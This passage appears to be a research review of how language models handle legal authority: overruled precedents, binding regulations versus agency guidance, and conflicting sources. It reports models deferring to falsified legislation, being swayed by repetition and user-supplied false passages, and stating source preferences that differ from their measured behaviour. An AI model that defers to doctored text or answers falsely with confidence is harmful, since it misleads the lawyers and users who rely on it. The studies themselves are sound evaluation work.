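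The model also treated criticism of a lawyer's argument as criticism of the case the lawyer had cited. In one opinion, the court rejected a claimant's overbroad reading of *Kail v. Heckler* but left the case itself unchanged. The model incorrectly identified this as narrowing *Kail*.

Demir and Canbaz ranked the groups from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measured how far each answer fell from the correct one, to reflect how serious each mistake was. The ranking doesn't account for which court wrote the later opinion. The Illinois bankruptcy court was outside the Ninth Circuit and didn't have to follow *Matthews*, so the case remained binding within the circuit after that court refused to follow it. If the full Ninth Circuit had rejected the rule, *Matthews* would no longer have been binding there. A label therefore shows whether a case is still good law only when combined with the rules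 about which courts bind which.

Demir and Canbaz also give conflicting accounts of how much text the models received. In describing the experiment, they write that they supplied only the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case, but in discussing its limitations, they write that they supplied the full opinion. Finding the right paragraph is a large part of the work in a long opinion, so the scores would show more ability if the models received the full text.

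### Finding the overruled case in a full opinion

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) used full opinions in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, presented at JURIX, a conference on law and computing. The study covers 236 U.S. Supreme Court overrulings in which a majority explicitly said it was overruling a precedent. The median opinion was about 17,600 words long, including concurrences and dissents.

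The researchers gave each model the overruling opinion and set three tasks. In the first, the model had to name every case the opinion overruled. In the second, the researchers named the overruled case and asked whether the opinion had overruled it, so the right answer was always "true". In the third, they swapped the two cases and asked whether the older one had overruled the newer one, so the right answer was always "false". The model could also answer "unknown" in the last two tasks.

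| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

In the first task, models sometimes named only one of several overruled cases, or picked a case that the opinion mentioned but did not overrule. Occasionally they named a case that did not appear in the opinion. For a 1914 decision, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a case from 1925, which the 1914 Court could not have overruled.

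The two best models failed the second task in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" only five times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times, but it answered "false" for 55 real overrulings. GPT-5's errors are worse for a lawyer because a confident "false", unlike an "unknown", doesn't prompt them to check.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow rules of thumb, since they can reject an impossible order of dates without understanding the opinion. That explains the results on the third task well, but is a weaker explanation for the lowest scores on the first two. Qwen3 was among the top three models on a leading test of long documents at the time, so its scores of 1% and 2% may be partly due to how the researchers ran it.

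Another gap in the second task is that every opinion had overruled the named case, so a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100%. The results don't show how often a model would answer "true" when an opinion had only cited or criticised the precedent.

Both models also did worse on older overrulings. GPT-5 named every overruled case in 82% of the overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of the 17 earlier ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell much less, from 75% to 65%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to training on mostly modern texts, which they say leaves the models less able to follow older legal language. Or GPT-5 may already have known many of the modern overrulings, because lawyers and journalists have written about them at length. The researchers didn't run the first task without the opinions, so the results don't show how much the scores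 depended on memory rather than reading.

### Checking claims about Supreme Court law

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) sets a task closer to fact-checking. A model must label a statement of law in everyday language as Supported, Refuted or Overruled, and name the Supreme Court cases that justify the label. The dataset has 6,294 claims, 500 of them Overruled. A language model wrote the claims from summaries of 3,299 cases on Oyez, a public archive of the Court's work, and created the Refuted ones by turning true claims into plausible false ones.

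To find overrulings, the researchers looked for claims from different cases that contradicted each other. There were more than 25 million possible pairs, too many for a language model to read. In a sample, 95% of contradictions fell within a certain range of textual similarity, so the researchers kept only the 199,203 pairs in that range. A language model found contradictions in 1,946 of these. The researchers then gave a model the dates of both rulings and told it to treat the rulings as consistent where it could and to reserve the Overruled label for clear cases.

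The last automatic check required the newer case to have a suitable outcome on Oyez, such as "reversed" or "remanded". This is weak evidence of an overruling, because those words describe what the Supreme Court did to the lower court's judgment in that case. The Court often reverses a lower court without overruling any of its own precedents, and it can overrule a precedent while affirming the lower court, as it did in *Payne*.

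Two people then checked a sample for the test set. They accepted 44 of 59 Overruled claims (75%), compared with more than 90% of the Supported and Refuted ones. They did not check the remaining 457 Overruled claims, which are in the training set, so a fair number are probably wrong.

Putta and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and did not break down the results by label. GPT-4o chose the right label for 68.4% of claims without web search and 65.6% with it. We can learn little from these figures about how well it recognizes overrulings, because only 43 of the 500 test claims are labeled Overruled, and a system that never gave that answer could still have scored 91%.

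The combined score, which also required the model to name the right cases, fell from 0.260 to 0.228 with search. Putta and colleagues explain that search returned loosely related cases and cases outside their list of 3,299. Part of the drop therefore comes from the scoring, because relevant cases missing from the list earned no credit. The drop in the share of correct labels is about 14 claims if the researchers used the full test set, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

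Other studies suggest that how much search helps depends on what the model can search. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that searching the Thai law in force helped models with repealed and amended sections. In a test on German statutes, *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) found that open web search, which doesn't filter statutes by the date they were in force, gave unstable gains, while a system that selected the version in force on the relevant date did substantially better.

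*CaseFacts* also has no way to mark a Supreme Court ruling that Congress has superseded, so a claim based on *Ledbetter* could be labeled Supported. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a small audit of AI systems on Indian contract law, did cover changes by statute. On ten cases about court-ordered performance of contracts and a 2018 amendment, GPT-5.2 got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five, though with so few cases a single answer moves a score by ten percentage points. Many of the errors repeated the law as it stood before the amendment. All three systems scored between 80 and 100% on the basic rules of forming a contract.

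### Recall, reading and tracing

Some of these tests measure recall, and others measure reading. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early test of pure recall, asked models for the exact year in which the Supreme Court overruled each of 279 cases. GPT-4o also had to rely on memory in *CaseFacts* when it had no web search. *LegalBench* (2023) gave the simplest reading test, asking whether a short excerpt overruled an earlier decision. The studies by Demir and Canbaz and by Zhang and colleagues used harder reading tests, though recall may also have helped the models.

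Recall is the ability a practising lawyer needs least from a model, because a citator covers more cases than any lawyer can remember and a model's knowledge stops when its training data end. A model trained before June 2026 will describe *Humphrey's* as weakened but still good law unless it searches for newer sources.

The lawyer most needs tracing, which means starting from the old case, finding the later decisions and statutes that affect it, and working out their combined effect on the point in question. Some of those decisions may themselves have lost force, as in the chains that Di Florio and colleagues formalised. Tracing requires reading, but the reading tests give models the most valuable information at the start. Zhang and colleagues gave each model the overruling opinion, whereas a lawyer starts without knowing whether one exists.

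A newer test is a little closer to legal practice. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on a model built by Westlaw's owner, uses 401 scenarios in which a user asks for a draft that relies on an overruled case, to test whether a model detects the problem. The results count towards a broader robustness score, on which Claude Opus 4.8 reached 78% and GPT-5.4 68%. Because that score also covers other skills, it does not show how often either model detected the overruled case.

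A test of tracing would give the model only the old case, a specific point and a way to search later law. *Booth* would be a good test item. A model that stopped at *Payne* might report that the Supreme Court had overruled *Booth*, which is also how Zhang and colleagues score it. A model that read *Payne* closely, or went on to *Bosse*, would answer that prosecutors may now present evidence of the loss to the victim's family but still may not ask the family what sentence the defendant deserves.

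## Can models tell legislation and regulations from agency guidance?

Much of the law that affects people day to day comes from government agencies rather than courts. An agency's website may carry regulations, which are binding, alongside manuals, letters, policy statements and answers to frequently asked questions, which are not. This guidance covers the same subjects as the regulations and is usually easier to read. Few tests have directly measured whether language models can tell the two apart. The closest large test, on European Union legislation, suggests that models accept official-looking text too readily, but its evidence that larger models do so more is weak.

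### What an agency document can do

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, agencies usually make regulations through a procedure called notice and comment. As the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the significant ones, and explains the basis of the final rule. A regulation made this way has the "force and effect of law".

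The Act exempts policy statements and interpretive rules, which cover most agency guidance, including most manuals and FAQs. An agency can issue these quickly because it doesn't have to consult anyone, but they lack the force of law.

The dispute in *Perez* shows how unstable agency guidance can be. Federal law entitles most employees to overtime pay but exempts administrative staff, among others. In 1999 and 2001, the Department of Labor wrote that mortgage-loan officers were not exempt. It issued new regulations in 2004, and in a 2006 letter it told a trade association that loan officers were exempt after all. In 2010 it withdrew the letter and returned to its first view, although the regulation had not changed since 2006. The Supreme Court held that the Department could reverse itself without notice and comment because it had not needed them to issue the letter.

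A model that relied on the 2006 letter today would be quoting a real document that the government has withdrawn. Citing the letter as binding law would have been wrong even in 2008, when it was current, because the binding texts were the statute and the 2004 regulation. But the letter still mattered to employers. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress can protect people who relied on an agency's earlier reading, and pointed to a provision that does so for overtime claims.

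### How much weight courts give an agency's view

In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court said that agency guidance that doesn't bind a court may still have "power to persuade". Its weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is, and whether it has been consistent. The Labor Department's letters on loan officers would have carried less weight because they were inconsistent.

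From 1984 to 2024, courts also applied a stronger rule, named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. If a statute was silent or ambiguous, a court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if the judges would have read the statute differently or the agency had changed its mind. The rule applied mainly to regulations and other formal decisions. In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Court limited opinion letters and manuals to *Skidmore* weight.

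The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a challenge to a regulation that made the owners of some herring boats pay for the government observers they carried. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, and may not defer to an agency just because the statute is ambiguous.

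Judges can still give an agency's reading of a statute *Skidmore* weight, especially if the agency adopted that reading soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept to it. Congress can also still delegate decisions to agencies. Some statutes tell an agency to define a term or to regulate where "appropriate", and a court then checks that the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents, including *Chevron*'s own ruling on the Clean Air Act.

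A separate rule governs an agency's reading of its own regulations. James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, wanted disability benefits backdated to his first application in 1982, and his claim depended on what "relevant" records meant in a regulation. The appeals court found the word ambiguous and accepted the agency's reading. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court had deferred too quickly. A court should defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the court has used every ordinary tool of interpretation. The agency's reading must also be reasonable, represent its official position, draw on its expertise, and reflect its considered judgment rather than a convenient argument for the lawsuit. *Loper Bright* concerned statutes and did not overrule *Kisor*.

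### Why a model may state the old rule

A model trained before June 2024 learned from texts that present *Chevron* as current law. Newer models' training data also covers *Loper Bright*, but probably includes much more text that assumes the old rule. According to the Cato Institute, federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions. The Supreme Court last deferred to an agency under *Chevron* in 2016, but lower courts had to keep applying it for another eight years, which produced more of these opinions.

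Search may not correct this. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that a retrieval system with no record of how law gains and loses validity cannot distinguish a valid rule from one that is merely common in its collection. A search for how courts treat an agency's interpretation would match thousands of older opinions that state the *Chevron* test clearly. A legal database can't delete them, because many of their rulings on particular agency actions are still good law.

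This explains how the error could arise, but not how often it does. *Loper Bright* was widely reported, so a strong model from 2026 will probably say that *Chevron* has been overruled if someone asks about it by name. The mistake seems more likely when the question doesn't mention deference. For instance, a model asked whether a challenge to a 2022 regulation will succeed might follow older opinions that upheld similar regulations only because they were permissible readings of the statute.

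### An example from tax law

In tax law, the meaning of "authority" can depend on the question. Suppose a woman reports $32,000 of income tax instead of the correct $40,000 because she deducted a cost that the law does not allow. She owes the missing $8,000. She may also owe a 20% penalty, or $1,600, because the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax.

The taxpayer can avoid the penalty if she had "substantial authority" for the deduction. The rules are in Treasury Regulation 1.6662-4, *Substantial understatement of income tax*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The sources supporting the deduction must carry substantial weight compared with those against it. She can meet this standard even if her chance of winning on the deduction is below 50%, so both sides can have substantial authority.

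| Source | Does it bind a court on the deduction? | Does it count as authority on the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Yes | Yes |
| Final regulation | Yes, if it is valid | Yes |
| Proposed regulation | No | Yes |
| Revenue ruling: the tax agency's published view of how the law applies to certain facts | No, but it may persuade | Yes |
| Private letter ruling: the agency's answer to another taxpayer | No | Yes, but it counts for less than a revenue ruling |
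| Treatise | No | No, though the sources it cites may count |

Revenue rulings do not have the same authority as Treasury regulations (Congressional Research Service, 2024). But the regulation on penalties also considers factors other than a source's type. A ruling on materially different facts carries little weight, and a document that explains its conclusion is usually more persuasive than one that merely states it. A well-reasoned reading of the statute can be enough without any other source.

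A source's authority can also change over time. Suppose the woman's best source is a private letter ruling that allowed another taxpayer the same deduction. The letter generally carries very little weight once it is more than ten years old, and it would no longer count as authority if the agency later published a revenue ruling that contradicted it.

A model could give agency guidance too much weight or too little. The regulation counts the tax agency's press releases as authority, but a lawyer would be wrong to cite one as binding on the deduction itself. A model that dismissed the private letter ruling because it doesn't bind courts would miss a possible defence to the penalty. Unlike the usual rules on which courts count, the regulation generally ignores where the taxpayer lives when weighing cases, although a controlling precedent from her own federal appeals court is enough by itself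 to give her substantial authority.

### A test on European Union legislation

The European Union test by Molfetta and colleagues uses LEGAL-LINK-EU, a dataset of 1,127 four-option multiple-choice questions based on 880 pairs of acts dating from 1953 to 2025. The questions cover seven relations in equal numbers. One act may repeal another, repeal it implicitly, make it obsolete, correct it, complete it, extend its validity or extend its application.

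One question is about which rules governed catches of herring and saithe, a relative of cod, on 30 December 1983, when a new regulation had just repealed an earlier one. The correct answer is that the new regulation governed saithe, while an older regulation still governed herring. A model that applied the repeal to both fish would answer incorrectly.

The researchers tested the models along four axes:

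- **Recall:** the model answers from memory.
- **Grounding:** it also receives the two acts.
- **Confidence:** it receives falsified versions of the acts that point towards a wrong answer.
- **Format:** the researchers change how the options appear, for instance by replacing the correct one with "none of the provided options is correct".

They ran the same kinds of tests on medical questions, with supporting passages in place of the acts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on LEGAL-LINK-EU and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

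| Model | Law: from memory | Law: real texts | Law: falsified texts | Medicine: from memory | Medicine: supporting passages | Medicine: falsified passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44 | 80 | 18 | 64 | 67 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 86 | 20 | 67 | 68 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47 | 68 | 32 | 63 | 64 | 12 |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53 | 87 | 20 | 68 | 69 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 54 | 88 | 14 | 81 | 83 | 52 |
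| GPT-OSS 120B | 63 | 93 | 13 | 84 | 86 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71 | 98 | 14 | 87 | 90 | 19 |

Giving models the real texts helped them a great deal in law, but supporting passages barely helped in medicine. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models have absorbed medical knowledge but depend on the documents they are given for legal questions. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. Medical exams cover widely taught material, whereas the EU questions cover topics few people have written about, such as herring quotas in 1983. Each EU question also comes with the two acts that answer it.

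Gains were much smaller in a German test. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, had 32 models write full legal opinions on 81 public-law exam cases. For seven of the models, they also supplied the statutes cited in the reference solutions, which raised scores by 2 to 6 points out of 100. Those models still had to identify the legal issues and apply the law to a long set of facts.

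The format tests suggest another reason for caution about multiple-choice scores. On general law exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the right answer about 65% of the time when it saw the options without the question. It scored about 52% when it saw the question but had to recognise that none of the other options was correct.

Scores on the EU questions also varied by relation. These are the percentages for the two strongest models:

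| Relation between the acts | GPT-OSS 120B, real texts | GPT-OSS 120B, falsified texts | Gemini 2.5 Flash, real texts | Gemini 2.5 Flash, falsified texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeals | 89 | 9 | 99 | 7 |
| Implicitly repeals | 93 | 9 | 99 | 5 |
| Makes obsolete | 96 | 17 | 95 | 13 |
| Corrects | 89 | 14 | 98 | 13 |
| Completes | 91 | 8 | 95 | 9 |
| Extends validity | 99 | 8 | 100 | 7 |
| Extends application | 92 | 30 | 97 | 44 |

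Llama 3.1 scored 62% on both implicit and explicit repeals, and the two strongest models did at least as well on implicit repeals as on explicit ones. Molfetta and colleagues nonetheless single out implicit repeals as a weakness, citing Llama's score. With real texts, these models had no obvious trouble with any of the seven relations.

### Do larger models defer more to false text?

When given falsified texts, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers had used a model to change dates, the scope of a rule, the ranking of provisions or the surrounding context. They scored all these changes together, so the results don't show whether models are easier to mislead about rank than about dates. GPT-OSS 120B answered 63% of the questions correctly from memory but only 13% with falsified texts, so it must have changed many answers from right to wrong. Falsifying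 just a fifth of the passages cut GPT-OSS 20B's score to 36%, well below its score with no documents.

Molfetta and colleagues report that larger models deferred more, and suggest that models trained to reason at length are better at rationalising what they read. The evidence for a size effect is uneven. Within the Qwen family, the larger model resisted false legal texts slightly better, and the two GPT-OSS models differed by less than one percentage point. The apparent trend depends heavily on Llama 3.1 8B, which resisted best but was the worst at using real texts. It is also unclear whether the problem is specific to law. The four smallest models did worse with false medical passages than with false legal texts, while the two GPT-OSS models did far better with the medical passages.

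The researchers' "citation sycophancy index" makes the size effect look stronger than it is. Lower values are supposed to mean more deference. If *G* is the share of correct answers with real texts and *C* the share with falsified ones, the index is

1 − (*G* − *C*) / (1 − *C*) = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *C*)

The right-hand side is the error rate with real texts divided by the error rate with falsified texts. A model can therefore appear more deferential just by making fewer mistakes with real texts. Llama 3.1 8B's index was 0.47 and GPT-OSS 120B's was 0.09. If GPT-OSS had had the same error rate as Llama with falsified texts, its index would still have been 0.11.

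Another problem is that some answers counted as wrong were reasonable given the falsified text. The falsified fishing regulation was worded to apply to all voyages and replace all temporary arrangements, so it was reasonable to answer that it governed both fish. In another question, the falsified text changed a threshold from 2,800 to 2,900 million ECU, the currency unit that preceded the euro. A model could detect that only by remembering the original figure. The prompt included a warning that details might be misleading, but the models had no second copy to check. A lawyer with a forged regulation and no access to the official database would probably make many of the same mistakes, and might make more by reading the text more accurately.

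Language models also wrote the questions, scored them during development and audited a sample of 100. The tested models were small or mid-sized and dated from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers let GPT-OSS and Gemini do little reasoning. We can't infer from these results how Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 would do. There is still a practical risk that a research tool will accept a doctored or outdated copy of a regulation without question.

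LEGAL-LINK-EU doesn't directly test whether models can tell law from guidance either, because it consists mostly of regulations, decisions and directives, which are all binding. A version that paired these with EU recommendations, which are not binding, would test this more directly.

### What a direct test would contain

Existing work on tax and immigration addresses related questions but not this one. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested whether models could check, complete and invent strategies for reducing tax. The task draws on statutes, cases and administrative guidance, but the researchers scored the strategies rather than the ranking of sources. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) looks for contradictions within the tax code and notes that empirical research on tax uses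 of language models is still sparse.

*ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) assembles 17,058 questions and answers about immigration law from sources that include federal regulations, precedent decisions, the immigration agency's policy manual and community websites. Claude Sonnet, without special training, got 25% of a sample of 101 questions fully right. However, a model could answer correctly from the manual without knowing that the manual isn't law. *Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (2026) comes closer to testing this because it scores an answer's legal basis separately from the residence permit and documents the answer recommends. But it has only 52 invented applicants, and naming the right provision is a different skill from noticing that official guidance contradicts it.

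A direct test would give a model a binding text and a piece of guidance that conflict, then ask which one a court must follow. The overtime dispute would make a good test item, with the model given the 2004 regulation, the 2006 letter, the 2010 interpretation and the date on which an employer asks for advice. If the date is in 2008, the correct answer is that the Department considers loan officers exempt but a court could disagree. If it is in 2012, the correct answer is that the Department has withdrawn the letter, but an employer who relied on it might still have a defence for the earlier period.

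The test would also need cases where the guidance is right, since a model that dismissed all guidance could otherwise score well. Some questions should ask what the agency is likely to do, because guidance is often the best evidence of that. Others should present the same passage once as a regulation and once as an FAQ, to see whether the model weighs it differently. A few should test whether the model accounts for *Loper Bright*, by keeping the facts identical and varying whether the court ruled before or after that decision on 28 June 2024.

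Social Security and drug regulation would also supply good test material. The Social Security manual that the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce against the agency would test whether a model treats internal instructions as creating enforceable rights. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration usually carries a notice that its recommendations are not binding. Some test copies should omit that notice, so that a model has to infer the document's status from who issued it and how.

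## How do models choose between sources that disagree?

A document's issuer often determines its legal status and is also a clue to whether its factual claims are true. A health ministry's count of measles cases, for example, is more likely to be right than a stranger's. But ministries make mistakes, and anyone can copy an official style. Models give weight to the named source of a claim, but in recent experiments, simply repeating a claim could outweigh the source, and impossible statistics could make a source more persuasive.

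### Changing only the label

Researchers isolate the effect of a source label by giving a model two conflicting statements, changing only the stated sources, and measuring how far the probability of each answer shifts. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models this way, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. It used fictional people, places and products so that the models could not answer from memory, and fictional sources so that the reputation of real newspapers could not affect the results.

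Each prompt contained two tables about the same person or thing that differed in one detail, such as a woman's nationality, and asked the model to choose between them. The researchers recorded the probability of answer A without any sources, and again with a source for each table:

source preference = *P*(A with sources) − *P*(A without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 55% without sources, and 80% when the prompt attributes A to a government agency and B to a social media user. That is a shift of 25 points towards the agency. The researchers averaged these shifts over 7,440 pairs of tables and showed every pair in both orders, because models tend to favour an option because of its position.

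All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven also ranked government agencies and newspapers above named individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, with individuals and social media users last. Models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers, while academic titles had only a weak effect.

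Following the label was reasonable in this test because nothing else favoured either table. Without labels, the reasonable answer was that the tables didn't settle the question. When the researchers offered that answer as an option, seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 5%, with or without labels.

Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for measuring its preference this way. Schuster and colleagues compared stated and measured preferences in 195 cases across models and pairs of sources. In 139 cases, the model's stated preference was for the same source as its measured preference but stronger, and in 38 it was for the other source.

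Labels that have little to do with reliability can also affect which sources models cite. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware* (2024), Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 were more likely to cite documents labelled as human-written, even when a language model had written the documents.

### Repetition can outweigh the source

Schuster and colleagues then set one government source against social media users and repeated the social media answer in three ways:

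| Support for the social media answer | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two users | 33.9 points |
| Two copies of the table, from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two users | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to the social media answer when the table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. They kept the government's answer when the table appeared once and named two users.

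Two people who report something independently are better evidence than one person who posts it twice, but the number of copies influenced the models far more than the number of sources. This is a problem for any tool that searches the web, where dozens of sites may carry the same press release.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen original and trained a copy to match the original's answers to prompts without repetition, even when the copy's own prompt repeated a table. The training minimised

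0.2 × *D*(original without repetition, copy without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(original without repetition, copy with repetition)

where *D* (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second penalises it for changing its answer because of the repetition.

They trained the copy on newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources with a prompt to consider credibility. When an unsourced table that appeared twice conflicted with a government table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6 (79.2%). The model's preference for the government table fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of its original preference. When the unsourced table conflicted with a social media table, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

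This is a good result for a small model and identical tables, but real collections are harder because web pages usually paraphrase one another and some of their agreement is independent confirmation. Schuster and colleagues say they do not know whether the method would work in more realistic settings. The training also preserves a model's existing ranking of sources, whether or not it is right for the question. A government agency, for example, may be the best source on a tax deadline but a poor one on its own misconduct.

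### Links as a measure of authority

*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether models can recognise authoritative sources and whether doing so improves their answers. It used five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, three from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3.

One task was to rank 10,000 web domains. The researchers used PageRank as the correct ranking. PageRank is Google's formula for scoring pages by the links they receive, with links from high-scoring pages counting for more. Qwen3 32B's ranking was the closest to PageRank, with a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. When a model compared several domains at once, adding text from the websites usually made its ranking match PageRank less closely. Another task was to rank 22,000 basketball players, films and songs by how many language editions of Wikipedia had an article on them.

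Both standards measure prominence more than expertise. A famous basketball player, for example, isn't an authority on much besides basketball. PageRank gave the social media domains in the dataset an average score of 6.0 out of 9, above government domains at 5.7 and educational ones at 5.6. It gave the education department of Xinjiang, a region of China, only 2, probably because few sites link to it. Qwen3 32B gave the department 9, which counts as a large error on this test but is the better judgement for a question about schools in Xinjiang. Yao and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that a respected specialist blog may score below a news aggregator.

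Counting citations to court decisions would cause similar errors. *Chevron* would rank very high although the Supreme Court has overruled it.

The last task is more useful because it doesn't depend on how well the models agree with PageRank. Yao and colleagues collected 120 yes/no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. The models scored the pages for relevance, usefulness or authority, and then answered from the highest-scoring ones. To judge authority, they saw only the web addresses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they used one page:

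| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

Choosing by authority improved every model's performance by 6 to 18 points. The models also had the web addresses when they answered from all ten pages, but did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. They evidently had some information about which sites were reliable but made little use of it until they had to score the sites separately.

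The size of the gain depends heavily on the questions. Yao and colleagues chose subjects prone to online misinformation and a mix of prominent and obscure sites, so there was plenty for an authority filter to remove. Such a filter would help less with scientific papers from equally reputable journals, and it could do harm if the best evidence came from an obscure site.

### Conflicting pages from the real web

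*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduced ConflictingQA, a dataset of controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that support each answer. The models of the time relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question. Signs of quality, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, had little effect.

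In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling models about a source's publisher helps. Their dataset, CONFACT, contains 611 claims for which GPT-4 found both supporting and opposing pages among the top Google results in September 2024. One claim was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over remarks by President Macron. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported this as likely, while the BBC carried Pogba's denial.

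The researchers used reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, at different stages. The table shows the results for two models that answered without writing out their reasoning. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights performance on true and false claims equally.

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
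| Remove pages from unreliable outlets | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Rank passages partly by reliability | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Describe the outlet next to each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Describing the outlet to the model as it wrote its answer worked best, but the gain was only about two points. Ge and colleagues mention a 10-point gain for Llama 3.1 in their text, but their results table doesn't support that figure. Ranking sources by reliability made answers worse. The researchers explain that a reliable outlet may not have the most relevant evidence, and that reducing a description to a single score loses information.

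Accuracy is a misleading measure on this dataset because 486 of the 611 claims are false. A program that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time, whereas Llama 3.1 was right 71% of the time without the ratings.

People also find these judgements difficult. The project's annotators had rated as trustworthy 70% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable. In a separate trial on 20 claims, four language-technology researchers got about half of their answers right with or without the ratings. That trial was too small to show whether the ratings help people.

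### The user as a source

A user can also supply a false source, for example by pasting an inaccurate passage into a question. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, gave models two passages that supported different answers to the same question, one as a database result and the other as part of the user's message. The six models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were already old when the paper was published.

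A false passage from the user misled the models more often than a false passage from the database, in extreme cases three times as often. Li and colleagues call this authority bias, although a user who asks a factual question has no particular authority on the answer. Part of the effect may come from the wording of the user's message, which told the model to read the user's passage and answer the question. A model that gave that passage more weight was partly following instructions.

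The models were also poor at recognising the false passage. When the researchers told five models where each passage came from and asked which was more credible, the models chose correctly 49 to 59% of the time, close to guessing. Given only the correct passage, they answered the original question correctly 88 to 94% of the time. The researchers had written the false passages to be plausible, so the text alone often contained little evidence that they were false. Much the same was true of the altered EU legislation that Molfetta and colleagues used. Li and colleagues got better results by splitting the conflicting sentences into single facts and checking each one with a web search.

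### How medicine grades evidence

Medicine's rules for weighing studies that disagree start from the usual ranking by design, which puts randomised trials above observational studies. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be otherwise similar and a large difference in outcome probably comes from the treatment. In an observational study, people or their doctors choose, so the groups may differ in other ways. If people who take vitamins live longer, it may be because they also smoke less.

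A systematic review uses a stated method to look for every study on a question and assesses them together, which guards against picking only the convenient ones. It can still be weak if the studies are weak. A preprint is a paper that its authors post before a journal has had it reviewed. Preprints can report any kind of study, so a preprint of a large randomised trial may be stronger evidence than a published case report. But a preprint needs a closer check, since reviewers may not have caught its errors yet.

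GRADE, the most widely used rating system, rates all the evidence on one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and observational evidence usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they received.
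- **Inconsistency:** unexplained disagreement between the studies.
- **Indirectness:** patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question.
- **Imprecision:** too few patients or events to estimate the effect well.
- **Publication bias:** signs that studies with disappointing results never appeared.

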